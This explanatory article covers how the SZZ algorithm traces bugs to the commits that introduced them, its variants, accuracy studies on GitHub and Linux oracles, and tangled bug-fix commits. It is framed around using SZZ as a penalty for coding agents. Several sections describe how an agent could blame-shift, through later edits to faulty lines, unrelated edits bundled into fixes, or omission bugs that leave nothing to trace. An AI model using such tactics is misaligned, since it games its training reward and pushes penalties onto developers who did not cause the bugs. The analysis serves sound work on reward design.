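# Shifting blame for bugs: SZZ attribution and tangled, split and refactoring commits

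## How does SZZ decide which commit introduced a bug?

SZZ is an algorithm that tries to find the change that introduced a bug. It starts from the change that fixed the bug, identifies the lines that the fix deleted or rewrote, and searches the project's history for the earlier change that last edited those lines. Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published the method in 2005, and the name comes from their initials. By 2020 more than 200 research papers had used it, according to Lenarduzzi, Palomba and colleagues (2020).

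SZZ outputs a list of commits, each of which has an author. A company that trains coding agents (AI systems that edit a repository and submit changes with little or no step-by-step human direction) could therefore use SZZ to work out which bugs came from an agent, and penalise the agent for them. The agent could raise its score by writing fewer bugs, or by blame-shifting, which means editing or committing in ways that lower the number of bugs charged to it without lowering the number it causes. How easy blame-shifting is depends on how SZZ works, which depends on how version control records history.

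### Commits, diffs and git blame

Most software projects keep their code in Git, a version-control system. Developers save each finished piece of work as a commit, which Git's glossary defines as a single point in the project's history. A commit records its author, a date and the state of the project's files, and points to its parent, the commit before it. A merge commit joins two lines of development, so it has more than one parent.

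Git stores each commit as a state of the code. Newcomers tend to picture a commit as a list of edits instead, and *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (GitHub, 2020) attributes much of the confusion around Git to that picture. A program produces a diff by comparing two states, marking lines found only in the older one with a minus sign and lines found only in the newer one with a plus sign. An edited line therefore appears as both a deletion and an addition, and SZZ works from the deletions.

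For each line of a file, the command git blame shows the last commit that changed it, with its author and date. Git doesn't separately record who wrote each line, so the command compares snapshots backwards until it reaches the commit in which the line took its present form. Git's handbook recommends the command to programmers who have found a faulty line and want to know when and why it was introduced. If a programmer copies code from one file into another, git blame by default names the commit that made the copy. The option -C makes it look for the commit in which the code was first written.

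Developers on shared projects often group their commits into a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Reviewers read the combined diff, automated checks run the tests, and someone merges the whole pull request, which can contain one commit or dozens. SZZ usually identifies individual commits as the source of a bug. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (2022) also considers a version that identifies the whole set of commits in a pull request.

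### A small history with one bug

Suppose agent A writes a commit, c1, with a Python function that adds up the first n prices in a list:

```
def total(prices, n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

In Python, range(n) counts from 0 to n − 1, which is n items. Agent A wrote range(n + 1), so the loop asks for one price too many and crashes when the list holds exactly n. A week later a human developer, author B, adds a second function lower down in the same file; this is c2. A user reports the crash, and two days after that a maintainer commits the fix, c3:

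```
-    for i in range(n + 1):
+    for i in range(n):
```

The fix deletes one old line. To find out where that line came from, SZZ runs git blame on the file as it stood at c2, the parent of c3:

```
c1 (agent A   2 March  1) def total(prices, n):
c1 (agent A   2 March  2)     s = 0
c1 (agent A   2 March  3)     for i in range(n + 1):
c1 (agent A   2 March  4)         s += prices[i]
c1 (agent A   2 March  5)     return s
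c2 (author B  9 March  6)
c2 (author B  9 March  7) def mean(prices, n):
c2 (author B  9 March  8)     return total(prices, n) / n
```

Line 3 belongs to c1. SZZ blames c1, and it is right: agent A wrote the bug.

### From the fix back to the culprit

SZZ first has to identify the commits that fix bugs. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) worked with CVS, an older version-control system, and Bugzilla, a database of bug reports. They searched commit messages for numbers that might refer to a bug report and gave each possible link two scores. The first score, from 0 to 2, was based on the message's wording. A link earned one point if the number had the form of a bug reference, and one if the message contained a word such as "fixed" or contained only numbers. The second score, from 0 to 4, was based on the report. A link earned one point for each condition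 it met: the database had at some time listed the bug as fixed, the commit message repeated the report's short description, the commit's author was assigned to the bug, or someone had attached one of the changed files to the report. They accepted a link if its second score was at least 2, or if both scores were at least 1.

These rules reject messages such as "Updated copyrights to 2004", where the number is a year. They also reject some real fixes. One developer of Eclipse, a large programming tool, typed bug 53784 instead of 53284, and the link scored 2 on wording and 0 on content. Even before this screening, the links covered only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% of those in Mozilla. If a bug's fix has no recognisable reference to it, SZZ doesn't process the bug and so attributes it to no commit.

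Much of the later work skips the search for fixes and gives SZZ a known set. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, collected 1,930 fixes in which the developer's commit message names the commit that introduced the bug. Only 212 of those fixes referred to a valid bug report.

Next, SZZ takes the diff between the fix and its parent. According to Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) in *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, it assumes that the bug was in the code the fix deleted or modified. Lines that the fix adds have no earlier version, so SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. In *Comparing text-based and dependence-based approaches for determining the origins of bugs*, Davies, Roper and Wood describe an Eclipse crash that developers fixed by putting a check for a missing value around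 existing code. The original method cannot identify any origin for that bug.

SZZ then runs git blame on the remaining lines in the fix's parent commit, because the fix has already overwritten the faulty text. At c3, the loop reads range(n), so git blame would return c3 itself.

A fix that touches several lines can be traced back to several earlier commits. In an example from Śliwerski and colleagues, the fix for bug 42233 changes lines 20 and 40 of Foo.java and deletes line 60. The CVS counterpart of git blame traces the three lines to three revisions, from 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. These revisions are candidates, and SZZ still has to decide which of them to treat as bug-introducing.

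### The issue-date filter

The oldest test of a candidate commit compares its date with the date of the bug report. For example, a user reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003, so the edits made in May and June cannot have caused the failure the user saw. That leaves only the February revision, which added a division by zero that looks like a plausible cause.

Śliwerski and colleagues called a candidate commit dated after the bug report a suspect, but they did not discard every suspect. They kept a suspect if it was itself a fix, because developers sometimes need several attempts and one attempt may repair another. They also kept a suspect if a fix for a different bug pointed to it with no conflict of dates. They called the rest hard suspects and discarded them. Later descriptions omit these exceptions. The SZZ variants that *A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* (da Costa,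 McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) compares remove every candidate dated after the report.

The reasoning behind the filter is sound, but the filter needs a dated bug report. Rosa and colleagues left it out of their own versions of SZZ by default because about 88% of the fixes in their data had no link to a bug report, and then tested each version with and without it. A second limit matters more when blame carries a penalty: the filter removes a candidate without looking for an older one. If author B had reworded the loop in c1 after the user's report and before the fix, blame would return B's commit, the filter would remove it, and the bug would have no blamed commit, so nobody would be penalized for agent A's mistake.

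### Variants of the algorithm

Researchers have since added two kinds of rules to the 2005 version of SZZ, usually called B-SZZ, for "basic". Filters exclude edits that could not have caused a bug, and selection rules choose among the remaining candidates.

Kim and colleagues proposed AG-SZZ, which ignores comments, blank lines and formatting. AG stands for annotation graph, which has a node for each line in each revision and an edge from each line to the line it evolved from. The graph makes it possible to trace a line back past a revision that only reformatted it, and to identify the function it belonged to at the time. When a commit rewrites a block of several lines, the graph connects every new line in the block to every old one, because it can't be used to determine which replaced which. Kim and colleagues also excluded fixes that changed an unusually large number of files.

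MA-SZZ, from da Costa and colleagues, adds a filter for meta-changes, which are commits that copy or merge branches or alter a file's properties without editing code. Campos Neto, da Costa and Kulesza built RA-SZZ on MA-SZZ in *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm* (2018). RA-SZZ uses the program RefDiff to recognise 13 kinds of refactoring, meaning changes to the structure or naming of code that should preserve its behaviour. It does not trace refactored lines in a fix, and if a trace reaches an earlier refactoring, it continues to the commit before. Davies and colleagues supplied the two rules for picking a single commit, which became L-SZZ and R-SZZ.

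| Variant | Lines of the fix it leaves out | Candidates it drops or looks past | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | None | Commits made after the bug report | All remaining candidates |
| AG-SZZ | Comments, blank lines, formatting | As B-SZZ, plus cosmetic edits and moved code | All remaining candidates |
| MA-SZZ | As AG-SZZ | As AG-SZZ, plus branch copies, merges and property changes | All remaining candidates |
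| RA-SZZ | As AG-SZZ, plus refactored lines | As MA-SZZ, plus refactorings the detector recognises | All remaining candidates |
| L-SZZ | As AG-SZZ | As MA-SZZ | The largest candidate, by number of lines added, deleted or changed |
| R-SZZ | As AG-SZZ | As MA-SZZ | The most recent candidate |

The rows for L-SZZ and R-SZZ describe the versions that da Costa and colleagues built on top of MA-SZZ. Every variant, as described, inherits the issue-date filter, but implementations often run without it.

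A made-up example from da Costa and colleagues illustrates five of the six. A cinema program checks whether a customer is old enough for a film and whether a loyalty card earns a discount. Change 1 writes the age check as "greater than 18" instead of "18 or over". Change 2 adds the discount at the wrong rate, with a comment above it. Change 3 copies the code to another branch without altering it. Change 4 fixes both mistakes and deletes the comment.

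B-SZZ traces the deleted comment as if it were code, which produces a false positive. AG-SZZ skips the comment but stops at the copy and blames change 3. MA-SZZ traces past the copy and correctly returns changes 1 and 2. L-SZZ returns only change 1, the larger of the two when comments are excluded, and R-SZZ returns only change 2, the later one, so each misses one of the two changes that introduced the bug.

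There is an argument for accepting that loss. Davies and colleagues describe two ways to read a fix that traces back to several commits. Either each line contributed to the bug and each commit deserves a share of the blame, or the program did not fail until the last piece was in place, so the last commit introduced the bug. R-SZZ follows the second reading. It was the most precise variant in the tests by Rosa and colleagues, though it still blames a wrong commit in roughly a third of its answers, or a quarter with the date filter. L-SZZ has a weaker rationale. It picks the largest candidate commit, regardless of how many of the fix's lines trace back to it. Davies and colleagues also tried choosing by that line count, as a separate rule. An author who makes large commits is therefore more likely to be blamed under L-SZZ than one who commits in small pieces.

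Newer versions of SZZ are not limited to whole lines or fixed rules. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) lists among them tools that trace individual tokens (a single operator or name), models trained to identify which lines matter, and language-model agents that investigate the commit history themselves.

### What people use the labels for

SZZ is used most for defect prediction. Researchers run it over a project's history to label each commit as bug-introducing or not, then train a model to predict the label for new commits before anyone merges them. Higo and colleagues describe SZZ labels as the ground truth of this field. Researchers also use these labels as benchmarks to compare predictors, so a model that has learned SZZ's mistakes can be scored as correct when it repeats them.

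Researchers have also studied when bugs arise and who writes them. The 2005 paper found that commits made on a Friday were slightly more likely than average to need a later fix (12.2% against 11.4% in Eclipse, and 46.2% against 41.5% in Mozilla). It also found that blamed commits in Eclipse touched an average of 7.5 files, compared with 2.6 for the others. Big changes may well be riskier, but they also contain more lines that a later fix could change, and SZZ alone cannot separate the two explanations. Da Costa and colleagues cite further work that relates blamed commits to time of day, developers' experience and code ownership.

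In statistics over thousands of commits, some false attributions may average out. But when the labels are used to train an agent, each attribution affects a particular author. A defect-based reward is a training signal that penalises a coding agent for bugs that an attribution method later traces to its commits. If that method is SZZ, the fix c3 leads to a penalty for agent A, because A wrote the blamed commit c1.

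### Last to touch, first to blame

SZZ finds the commit that last changed a line, which may not be the commit that introduced the bug. The 2005 paper defines its target textually, as a change that a later fix undoes. It lists as future work how to decide which change is responsible when several have altered the same location.

Some bugs are introduced by more than one commit. In one *SZZBench* scenario, one commit adds half of a faulty condition, a second adds the other half on the same line, and a single fix corrects both halves. The answer key lists both commits. Tracing by line finds only the second commit, because it was the last to change the line, while tracing by token finds both.

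In other cases, the faulty line is not the one that was repaired. Davies and colleagues point out that a developer may not fix a bug where it began, and they consider this a potentially more serious flaw than the problem with added lines. Rosa and colleagues also mention bugs that come from external dependencies, such as libraries. SZZ can't detect these because it finds only bugs that arise from changes to the project's own source code.

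A search based on the program's behaviour would avoid some of this. The command git bisect starts with one version that works and one that fails, then tests versions in between until it finds the first that fails. It doesn't use information about who edited which line, but unlike SZZ, it needs a test that exposes the bug.

The loop in total() was an easy case for SZZ because c2 didn't change it. If author B had rewritten line 3 in c2 for any reason and kept the "+ 1", git blame would have returned c2, and author B would have received the penalty for agent A's bug.

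## How often does SZZ blame the right commit?

Researchers evaluate SZZ by comparing the commits it blames with an oracle, a set of bug fixes whose bug-introducing commits someone has already identified. Precision is the share of blamed commits that introduced the bug, recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that SZZ finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On two oracles built from developers' own notes, the original algorithm finds 69% and 58% of the bug-introducing commits, and about 60% of the commits it blames did not introduce the bug.

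Those scores depend on what the oracle counts as right, and for some bugs people can reasonably disagree about that.

### Which commit is the right one?

The function total() from the earlier example reads one price too many. Suppose its first caller puts a zero at the end of every list, so the extra read adds nothing and the program works. Author B's commit c2 then adds mean(), which passes lists without the extra zero, and the program crashes. Agent A's commit c1 contains a latent fault, meaning one that is present in the code but causes no failure. The triggering commit is c2, because the failure first appears there.

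Two different repairs would stop the crash, and SZZ blames a different commit for each. If the maintainer corrects the loop in total(), SZZ traces the deleted line to c1. If the maintainer instead makes mean() add the missing zero, SZZ traces the deleted line to c2 and blames author B.

*How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, proposes a way to define which commit introduced a bug without looking at which lines the fix changed. It uses a "perfect test", an imaginary test that can run on every past version of a program and fails only where the bug is present, judged by the requirements and external software of that time. The first-failing change is the oldest version in the unbroken run of failures leading up to the fix. If the code in that change made the test fail, the change introduced the bug, and the bug is intrinsic. If the cause was outside the repository, the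 bug is extrinsic and no commit introduced it.

One extrinsic bug appeared in ElasticSearch, a search engine that could download plugins from GitHub. About seven months after developers wrote the download code, GitHub changed the interface that code relied on, and downloads stopped working. The fix edited the old lines, so SZZ would blame a commit that was correct when its author wrote it.

Under the perfect-test model, either c1 or c2 could count as introducing the bug in total(), depending on what the test runs. A test that calls the function directly with an unpadded list fails from c1 onwards, while a test of the whole program passes until c2. The model also allows only one bug-introducing change per bug. The answer keys in *SZZBench* instead list every commit whose change was necessary for the failure, so they would list both c1 and c2. For copied code, Higo and colleagues also distinguish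 the commit that first wrote a faulty line from the commit that copied it to the place the fix repairs, and they specify which one counts in each scenario.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues applied their model to 57 bugs in Nova, part of the cloud platform OpenStack, and 59 in ElasticSearch. They couldn't build perfect tests, so they used bug reports, review discussions and old code to work out what such tests would have shown. They found the bug-introducing commit for 72 of the 116 bugs. For 11 more they were sure one existed but couldn't find it, and for 16 they couldn't decide whether the bug was intrinsic or extrinsic. The remaining 17 were extrinsic (21% of the Nova bugs and 9% of the ElasticSearch bugs). That last count may be too high because one of their rules of thumb let them assume that code had been correct when written if it was more than two years old when someone reported the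 bug. A fault that stayed latent for three years would then count as extrinsic.

They then ran four versions of SZZ on the bugs whose origin they had determined. The F1 scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 (the abstract gives the lower end as 0.44), and much of that spread comes from the counting rule. For one Nova bug, SZZ blamed three commits and one of them was right. That is one hit and two errors if every blamed commit counts, but one hit and no errors if SZZ only has to be right at least once. The original SZZ scores 0.44 on Nova under the first rule and 0.70 under the second. The first rule is the relevant one for a reward, because a penalty would reach the author of every blamed commit. Precision under that rule is 0.32 on Nova and 0.31 on ElasticSearch.

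Blaming a single candidate commit helped, but whether the earliest or latest candidate was the better choice depended on the project. Blaming the earliest gave an F1 of 0.68 on Nova and 0.43 on ElasticSearch, while blaming the latest gave 0.52 on Nova and 0.51 on ElasticSearch.

### Fixes in which developers name the culprit

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues judged other people's code themselves, whereas Rosa and colleagues looked for the developers' own judgement in commit messages such as "fixes a search bug introduced by 2508e12". They searched 19,603,736 commits that developers had pushed to GitHub between March 2011 and April 2020. A program kept messages that contained a word for fixing, a word for a bug and a commit identifier, then analysed the grammar of each sentence to check that the three belonged together. Two people read each of the 3,585 commits that passed, and the team dropped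 any that either reader thought irrelevant or ambiguous. This left 1,930 fixes, about one in 10,000 of the original commits.

Most versions of SZZ have to recognise code comments, whose syntax varies by programming language, so the team tested them on the 1,115 fixes written in eight common languages. B-SZZ, the original algorithm, had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.39. R-SZZ, which blames only the most recent candidate commit, had a recall of 0.57 and the best precision, 0.66.

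The issue-date filter raised the precision of R-SZZ to 0.73, but that figure is a best case because most of the fixes had no bug report. For those fixes, the researchers invented a report date 60 seconds after the true bug-introducing commit, which lets the filter remove almost every later commit. On the 129 fixes with real reports, the filter raised precision only from 0.64 to 0.67.

The tool SZZ Unleashed had the highest recall, 0.72, but a precision of only 0.09. For three fixes alone, it blamed 72 commits, three of them correctly, so penalties based on its results would have fallen on 69 commits for bugs they did not introduce.

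For 311 of the 1,115 fixes, no version of SZZ found the right commit. In some of these, the fix did not touch the faulty line. For example, a fix in the project thcrap changed line 289, but the bug had been introduced on line 290. In others, the added lines fixed the bug and the deleted lines were incidental. A third group involved reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones. A revert restores old lines, and git blame then attributes those lines to the revert.

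*A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to 24 million commits and tested 1,258 fixes. The scores hardly changed. A new rule that ignores reverts raised precision by about one percentage point.

### The Linux kernel

An oracle with one or two fixes per project can't show how SZZ performs across a project's whole history. The Linux kernel allows such a test. Since October 2013, its developers have marked many fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug, and reviewers see this line along with the code. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) collected 76,046 such fixes up to November 2022 and ran six versions of SZZ on them. They didn't use the issue-date filter because they had no bug tracker to take dates from.

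| Variant | Precision, GitHub fixes | Recall, GitHub fixes | Precision, Linux | Recall, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| L-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The GitHub columns repeat the 2021 results without the date filter. R-SZZ loses most of its lead on Linux, where its F1 falls from 0.61 to 0.51 and all six versions score between 0.46 and 0.51.

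Lyu and colleagues also sorted the kernel fixes by what happened when B-SZZ tried to trace them.

| Result for B-SZZ | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every commit the developer named | 57.7% |
| Found some of them | 1.3% |
| The fix deletes no lines | 17.5% |
| The named commit adds no lines | 0.5% |
| The named commit is further back in the history of a deleted line | 4.1% |
| It is elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
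| It is elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| It is in the history of another file | 7.2% |

Add-only fixes, which add lines and delete none, are the largest cause of failure. They are about twice as common in Linux as among the GitHub fixes, where Lyu and colleagues counted 8.9%. Excluding them raises B-SZZ's recall on Linux from 0.58 to 0.70, so they explain much of the difference between the two oracles.

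More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits share no file with the commit that fixed them. (The 7.2% in the table is lower because it leaves out add-only fixes and any fix that B-SZZ traced correctly.) In one case, a commit changed a constant that several files used, so each file needed a unit conversion. The commit missed one file, and a later fix added the conversion there. That file's code had been correct until somebody else changed the constant, so searching its history leads to the wrong author.

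The 4.1% of fixes where the bug lies deeper in a line's history are easier to recover. Lyu and colleagues wrote a version of SZZ that runs git blame repeatedly, back to the first version of each line, and returns every commit on the way. It found the named commit for 3,115 fixes that B-SZZ had missed. In 1,489 of them, the bug had been there since the line's first version, but a single run of git blame stopped at a later edit. This version also wrongly blames more commits, since these histories contained 3.76 commits on average and as many as 35.

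### When the developer's answer is wrong

Developers know their project but can still name the wrong commit as the source of a bug. In one kernel fix for a deadlock (a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever), the developer named a commit that dealt with a different deadlock. SZZ blamed another commit, which had put a lock in the wrong place. Lyu and colleagues concluded that SZZ was right, but its answer counts as an error when scored against the oracle.

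To see how common such problems are, three of the researchers checked a random sample of 383 fixes. They judged that the named commit clearly pointed to the cause of the bug in about 81% of them. In another 7%, they knew too little about the kernel to decide. In the rest, the named commits included failed earlier repairs, commits whose code was broken by later changes, and commits that only introduced the function where the bug later appeared. The percentages are approximate because the published counts add up to 387, not 383. Labelling errors on this scale would still be too few to explain a precision of 0.42.

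The convention of naming a single bug-introducing commit may matter more. About 96% of the kernel fixes name only one, as do 1,113 of the 1,115 GitHub fixes. B-SZZ returns an average of 1.76 commits per kernel fix, excluding fixes it cannot trace. If two commits caused a bug and the developer named one, the other counts as a false positive when SZZ returns it. The convention also favours R-SZZ and L-SZZ, which return one commit by design. Lyu and colleagues leave open whether most bugs have a single origin or developers just record one.

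Both oracles also have a selection bias, because they contain only bugs whose origin a developer found and chose to record. Some developers probably found it with git blame, which SZZ also uses. In those cases, the developer and SZZ could both blame the same wrong commit, and the oracle would count SZZ's answer as correct.

### Testing on made-up histories

In a real project, a fix may follow a reformatting, a merge and two partial repairs, so when SZZ blames the wrong commit, you can't tell from the error which of them caused it. A hand-built history can isolate each condition. *Uncovering the Challenges*, a 2025 study by Serifoğlu and Tüzün, built one repository of difficult cases this way. SZZ had an F1 of 0.50 on the difficult bugs and 0.67 on ordinary ones.

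*SZZBench* (November 2026) does it on a larger scale. It contains 279 scenarios in 17 categories, such as reverts, merges, copied code and bugs with several causes. Each scenario is a short description that a program turns into an ordinary Git repository, with the same commits every time. The SZZ tool receives the repository and the identifier of the fix. In 267 of the scenarios, the tool passes only if it returns exactly the commits in the answer key.

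Higo and colleagues compare each tool with 26 naive baselines. Some use the author or wording of commit messages, some use a commit's position in the history, and others blame whoever last touched a file or every line that the fix deletes. One baseline always blames the second commit in the repository, regardless of the code. It passes 160 scenarios because the second commit is the correct answer in those histories. PyDriller, a widely used tool that includes a version of SZZ, passes 161.

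PyDriller and the baseline, which always blames the second commit, both succeed in only 97 scenarios. PyDriller also succeeds in 64 where the second commit is the wrong answer, and fails in 63 where the baseline succeeds. Their totals, 161 and 160, are close by coincidence, not because PyDriller is guessing. Because methods can succeed in different scenarios, two with the same overall accuracy could blame quite different authors for bugs.

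Higo and colleagues ran four tools in nine configurations. All nine fail all 17 omission and deletion scenarios, in which someone left out or removed necessary code. In 14 of these, the fix only adds code, and every configuration returns an empty answer. A reward based on one of these tools would not penalize the agent for such a bug.

Tracing individual tokens instead of whole lines changes which scenarios fail. The token-level version passes 164 scenarios, against 156 for the same algorithm working on lines, with 31 gained and 23 lost. Eight of the gains come from histories with noise between the bug and the fix, where formatting changes no longer divert the trace. Many of the losses come from fixes like one that turns "return locked" into "return !locked". SZZ can trace this fix by line because it deletes an old line, but by token it only inserts an exclamation mark, which leaves nothing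 to trace. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues had earlier found similarly mixed results on real code, where token-level tracing helped slightly on Nova and did worse on ElasticSearch.

The results also depend on the tool's settings. SZZ Unleashed passes 156 scenarios when it traces each line's history back one step, and 28 when it traces back three steps, its default. In every scenario that it passes at one step but fails at three, it still finds all the right commits but also blames wrong ones.

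As Higo and colleagues point out, these numbers don't estimate accuracy on real projects, because the mix of scenarios does not reflect how often each condition occurs. *SZZBench* shows that the way a commit history is arranged can change SZZ's result, but the kernel data are better evidence of frequency.

### Random and steerable error

Suppose an agent causes 10 bugs and SZZ traces 60% of them to it, so the agent is penalized for six. If SZZ misses the other four at random, regardless of how the agent structures its commits, the agent has to halve its bugs to halve its expected penalty. Random error makes the reward noisier, so training may need more examples, but fewer bugs still mean a smaller penalty on average.

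Suppose that one way of committing lowers the traced share from 60% to 30%. The agent still causes 10 bugs but is penalized for three instead of six. This kind of error is steerable, meaning that it depends on something the agent controls. The agent can reduce its penalty by changing how it commits, without improving its code.

Some of SZZ's errors are close to random from the agent's point of view. One source is bugs that appear because GitHub changed an interface. Another is a random seed in Python, which Higo and colleagues found makes the number of scenarios L-SZZ passes vary between 152 and 155. Other errors depend on the commits themselves. A later edit to a faulty line can move the blame to whoever made the edit, and an agent can make such edits or leave code that others are likely to edit. An agent can also influence whether its mistakes are wrong lines, which a fix will usually replace,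 or missing checks, which a fix may only add.

Steerable errors are also repeatable. Higo and colleagues reran each configuration in *SZZBench* with the same inputs, software versions and settings, and got the same results. A commit pattern that diverts blame once is therefore likely to do so again in similar code, and reinforcement learning favours actions that are repeatedly rewarded.

The accuracy scores above may therefore be too optimistic for a system that uses SZZ to assign penalties. The kernel's developers had no SZZ penalty to avoid, yet later edits still hid the bug-introducing commit in 4.1% of their fixes. An agent that gains from such edits could make them more often, which would lower SZZ's recall for that agent's bugs below the figure measured on Linux.

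## What happens when a bug fix is mixed with unrelated edits?

A tangled commit mixes changes made for unrelated purposes. For example, a developer who fixes a crash may also reword some log messages in the same commit. SZZ can't distinguish the deleted lines related to the crash from the others, so it traces them all and can blame someone who had no part in the bug.

### One bug, two commits charged

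Suppose the maintainer who fixed total() also did some tidying. Developer C was the last to edit three log messages, in c0, a 40-line commit older than c1. The maintainer rewrites them in c3 along with the loop:

```
prices.py
-    for i in range(n + 1):
+    for i in range(n):

checkout.py
-    log("start")
+    log("checkout started")
     ...
-    log("pay")
+    log("payment sent")
     ...
-    log("end")
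+    log("checkout finished")
```

The fix now deletes four lines. SZZ traces the loop to c1 and the log messages to c0. Log messages are code, so the filters for comments and formatting don't remove them. The issue-date filter doesn't remove c0 either, because c0 is older than the bug report. Both commits remain candidates, and each author's penalty depends on the rule for dividing blame.

| Rule | Penalty for agent A (c1) | Penalty for developer C (c0) |
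|---|---|---|
| Charge every candidate in full | 1 | 1 |
| Split equally between candidates | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Split by number of affected lines | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Charge the commit that owns most of the affected lines | 0 | 1 |
| Charge the largest commit (L-SZZ) | 0 | 1 |
| Charge the most recent commit (R-SZZ) | 1 | 0 |

Agent A wrote the bug, so the right answer is 1 and 0. Every rule would have produced this answer if the maintainer had put the log messages in a separate commit.

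Giving every candidate the full penalty is unfair to developer C, but agent A still receives the full penalty however many unrelated lines the fix contains. Splitting the penalty by line keeps the total at one per bug, but unrelated edits reduce agent A's share. If a fix deletes b faulty lines from one commit and u unrelated lines from others, the faulty commit receives b/(b + u) of the penalty. With three log messages, agent A receives a quarter of the penalty, and with ten it would receive one eleventh.

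The majority rule assigns agent A no blame when another commit accounts for more of the deleted lines. L-SZZ also picks c0, but only because c0 is a larger commit than c1. R-SZZ is right only because the log messages are older than the bug. If author B had reworded one of them in c2, R-SZZ would have blamed c2.

The result is worse when the repair itself only adds lines. If the maintainer had stopped the crash by adding a check and deleting nothing, SZZ would normally have returned no commit. With the log message edits in the same fix, SZZ would have three lines to trace, and all six rules would wrongly blame developer C alone.

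Whoever writes a bug fix decides what other edits go into the commit, and so can influence which earlier commits SZZ wrongly blames. An agent that repairs its own bugs could exploit this.

### How much of a bug-fixing commit repairs the bug?

Kim Herzig and SZZ co-inventor Andreas Zeller were the first to use the term "tangled changes", according to *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025). In 2013 they examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects. They judged 298 tangled and 251 not tangled, and couldn't decide about the other 2,498.

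Later papers quote a rate of 15% from this work, but one gives it as "up to 15%" and another as "at least 15%". Based on the work's counts, the rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the undecided commits were tangled, to 92%, if all of them were. More recent estimates also vary, with *Atomizer* (2026) citing a range of 11% to 40%. Researchers disagree partly because some treat a new test or a corrected comment as tangling, while others count only unrelated changes to the program.

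Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* by labelling individual lines. They recruited volunteers with a computing degree or at least a year of Java experience, 64 of whom did some labelling. A web tool showed each volunteer the commits that fixed a bug, and the volunteer had to label every changed line as a bug fix, test, documentation, refactoring, whitespace or unrelated improvement. Four people labelled each line independently, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The data cover 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, which fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects.

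| Label | All changed lines | Lines in production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No majority, and nobody chose "bug fix" | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No majority, and somebody chose "bug fix" | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Production code here means Java files other than tests and examples. Tests are the largest category overall, and adding a test to a bug fix is good practice. But if the fix also rewrites an existing test, SZZ can blame the person who wrote that test, unless the tool skips test files, which is easy because most projects keep them in separate folders.

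The table pools all lines, so large commits dominate it. Herbold and colleagues also calculated the share for each commit, and the median was 25.0% for all changed lines. They give a range of 22% to 38%. The lower end is the bottom of the median's confidence interval (22.2%), and the upper end is the top of that interval (29.2%) plus the 8.9% of lines that might be part of the fix but had no majority. The abstract gives a different range, 17% to 32%.

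For production code, the paper gives a range of 66% to 87% in the abstract, 60% to 93% in the discussion, and 69% to 93% in the summary. The journal version (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2022) still contains all three. The underlying figures are a median of 75.0%, a confidence interval from 70.6% to 79.2%, and 14.3% of lines in dispute. Applied to these figures, the method that produced 22% to 38% gives about 71% to 93%, which matches the upper end in the discussion and the summary but none of the three lower ends. The best reading is that in a typical fix, 71% to 93% of the changed production lines repair the bug.

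Across all production lines, the share that belongs to a fix is lower, at 49%, or 64% if every disputed line is counted as part of a fix. A minority of commits contain a lot of other work, which lowers the overall share. If blame were split by line, those commits would cause most of the misplaced blame.

Some variants of SZZ ignore comments and whitespace. Of the production lines that are not documentation or whitespace, about 70% repair the bug, 10% do not, and 20% are in dispute. These shares don't translate directly into shares of blame, because the volunteers labelled both added and deleted lines, and SZZ traces only deleted ones.

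Accidental mislabeling explains only a minority of the disputed lines. Herbold and colleagues estimated that a volunteer mislabels a line of production code by accident with probability p of about 9%. If accidents were the only cause of disagreement, exactly two of the four volunteers would mislabel 6p²(1 − p)², or about 4%, of the lines, leaving no majority. The actual share of lines without a majority was more than three times as high. Most of the disagreement was about whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

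Some of these questions may have no right answer. Suppose a program crashes because it uses a missing value, and the developer puts a check around the line that uses it. This indents the line, so the diff shows it as deleted and added again. It's unclear whether the line is part of the repair or was only reindented. If the developer instead adds a check above the line and exits early if the value is missing, the line doesn't change and SZZ has nothing to trace.

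Herbold and colleagues also estimated that tangling could make SZZ blame extra commits for 5% to 24% of bugs, even with a version that skips tests, comments, whitespace and any refactoring a program can detect. This range excludes bugs where tangling already causes errors in the labels of the fix itself. The estimate is 5% if every disputed line belongs to the fix and 24% if none does.

### Separating the edits again

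Untangling means splitting a tangled commit into smaller ones that each serve a single purpose. Most methods first cut the diff into hunks, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines. They then group hunks that show signs of belonging together, such as when one hunk calls a function in another.

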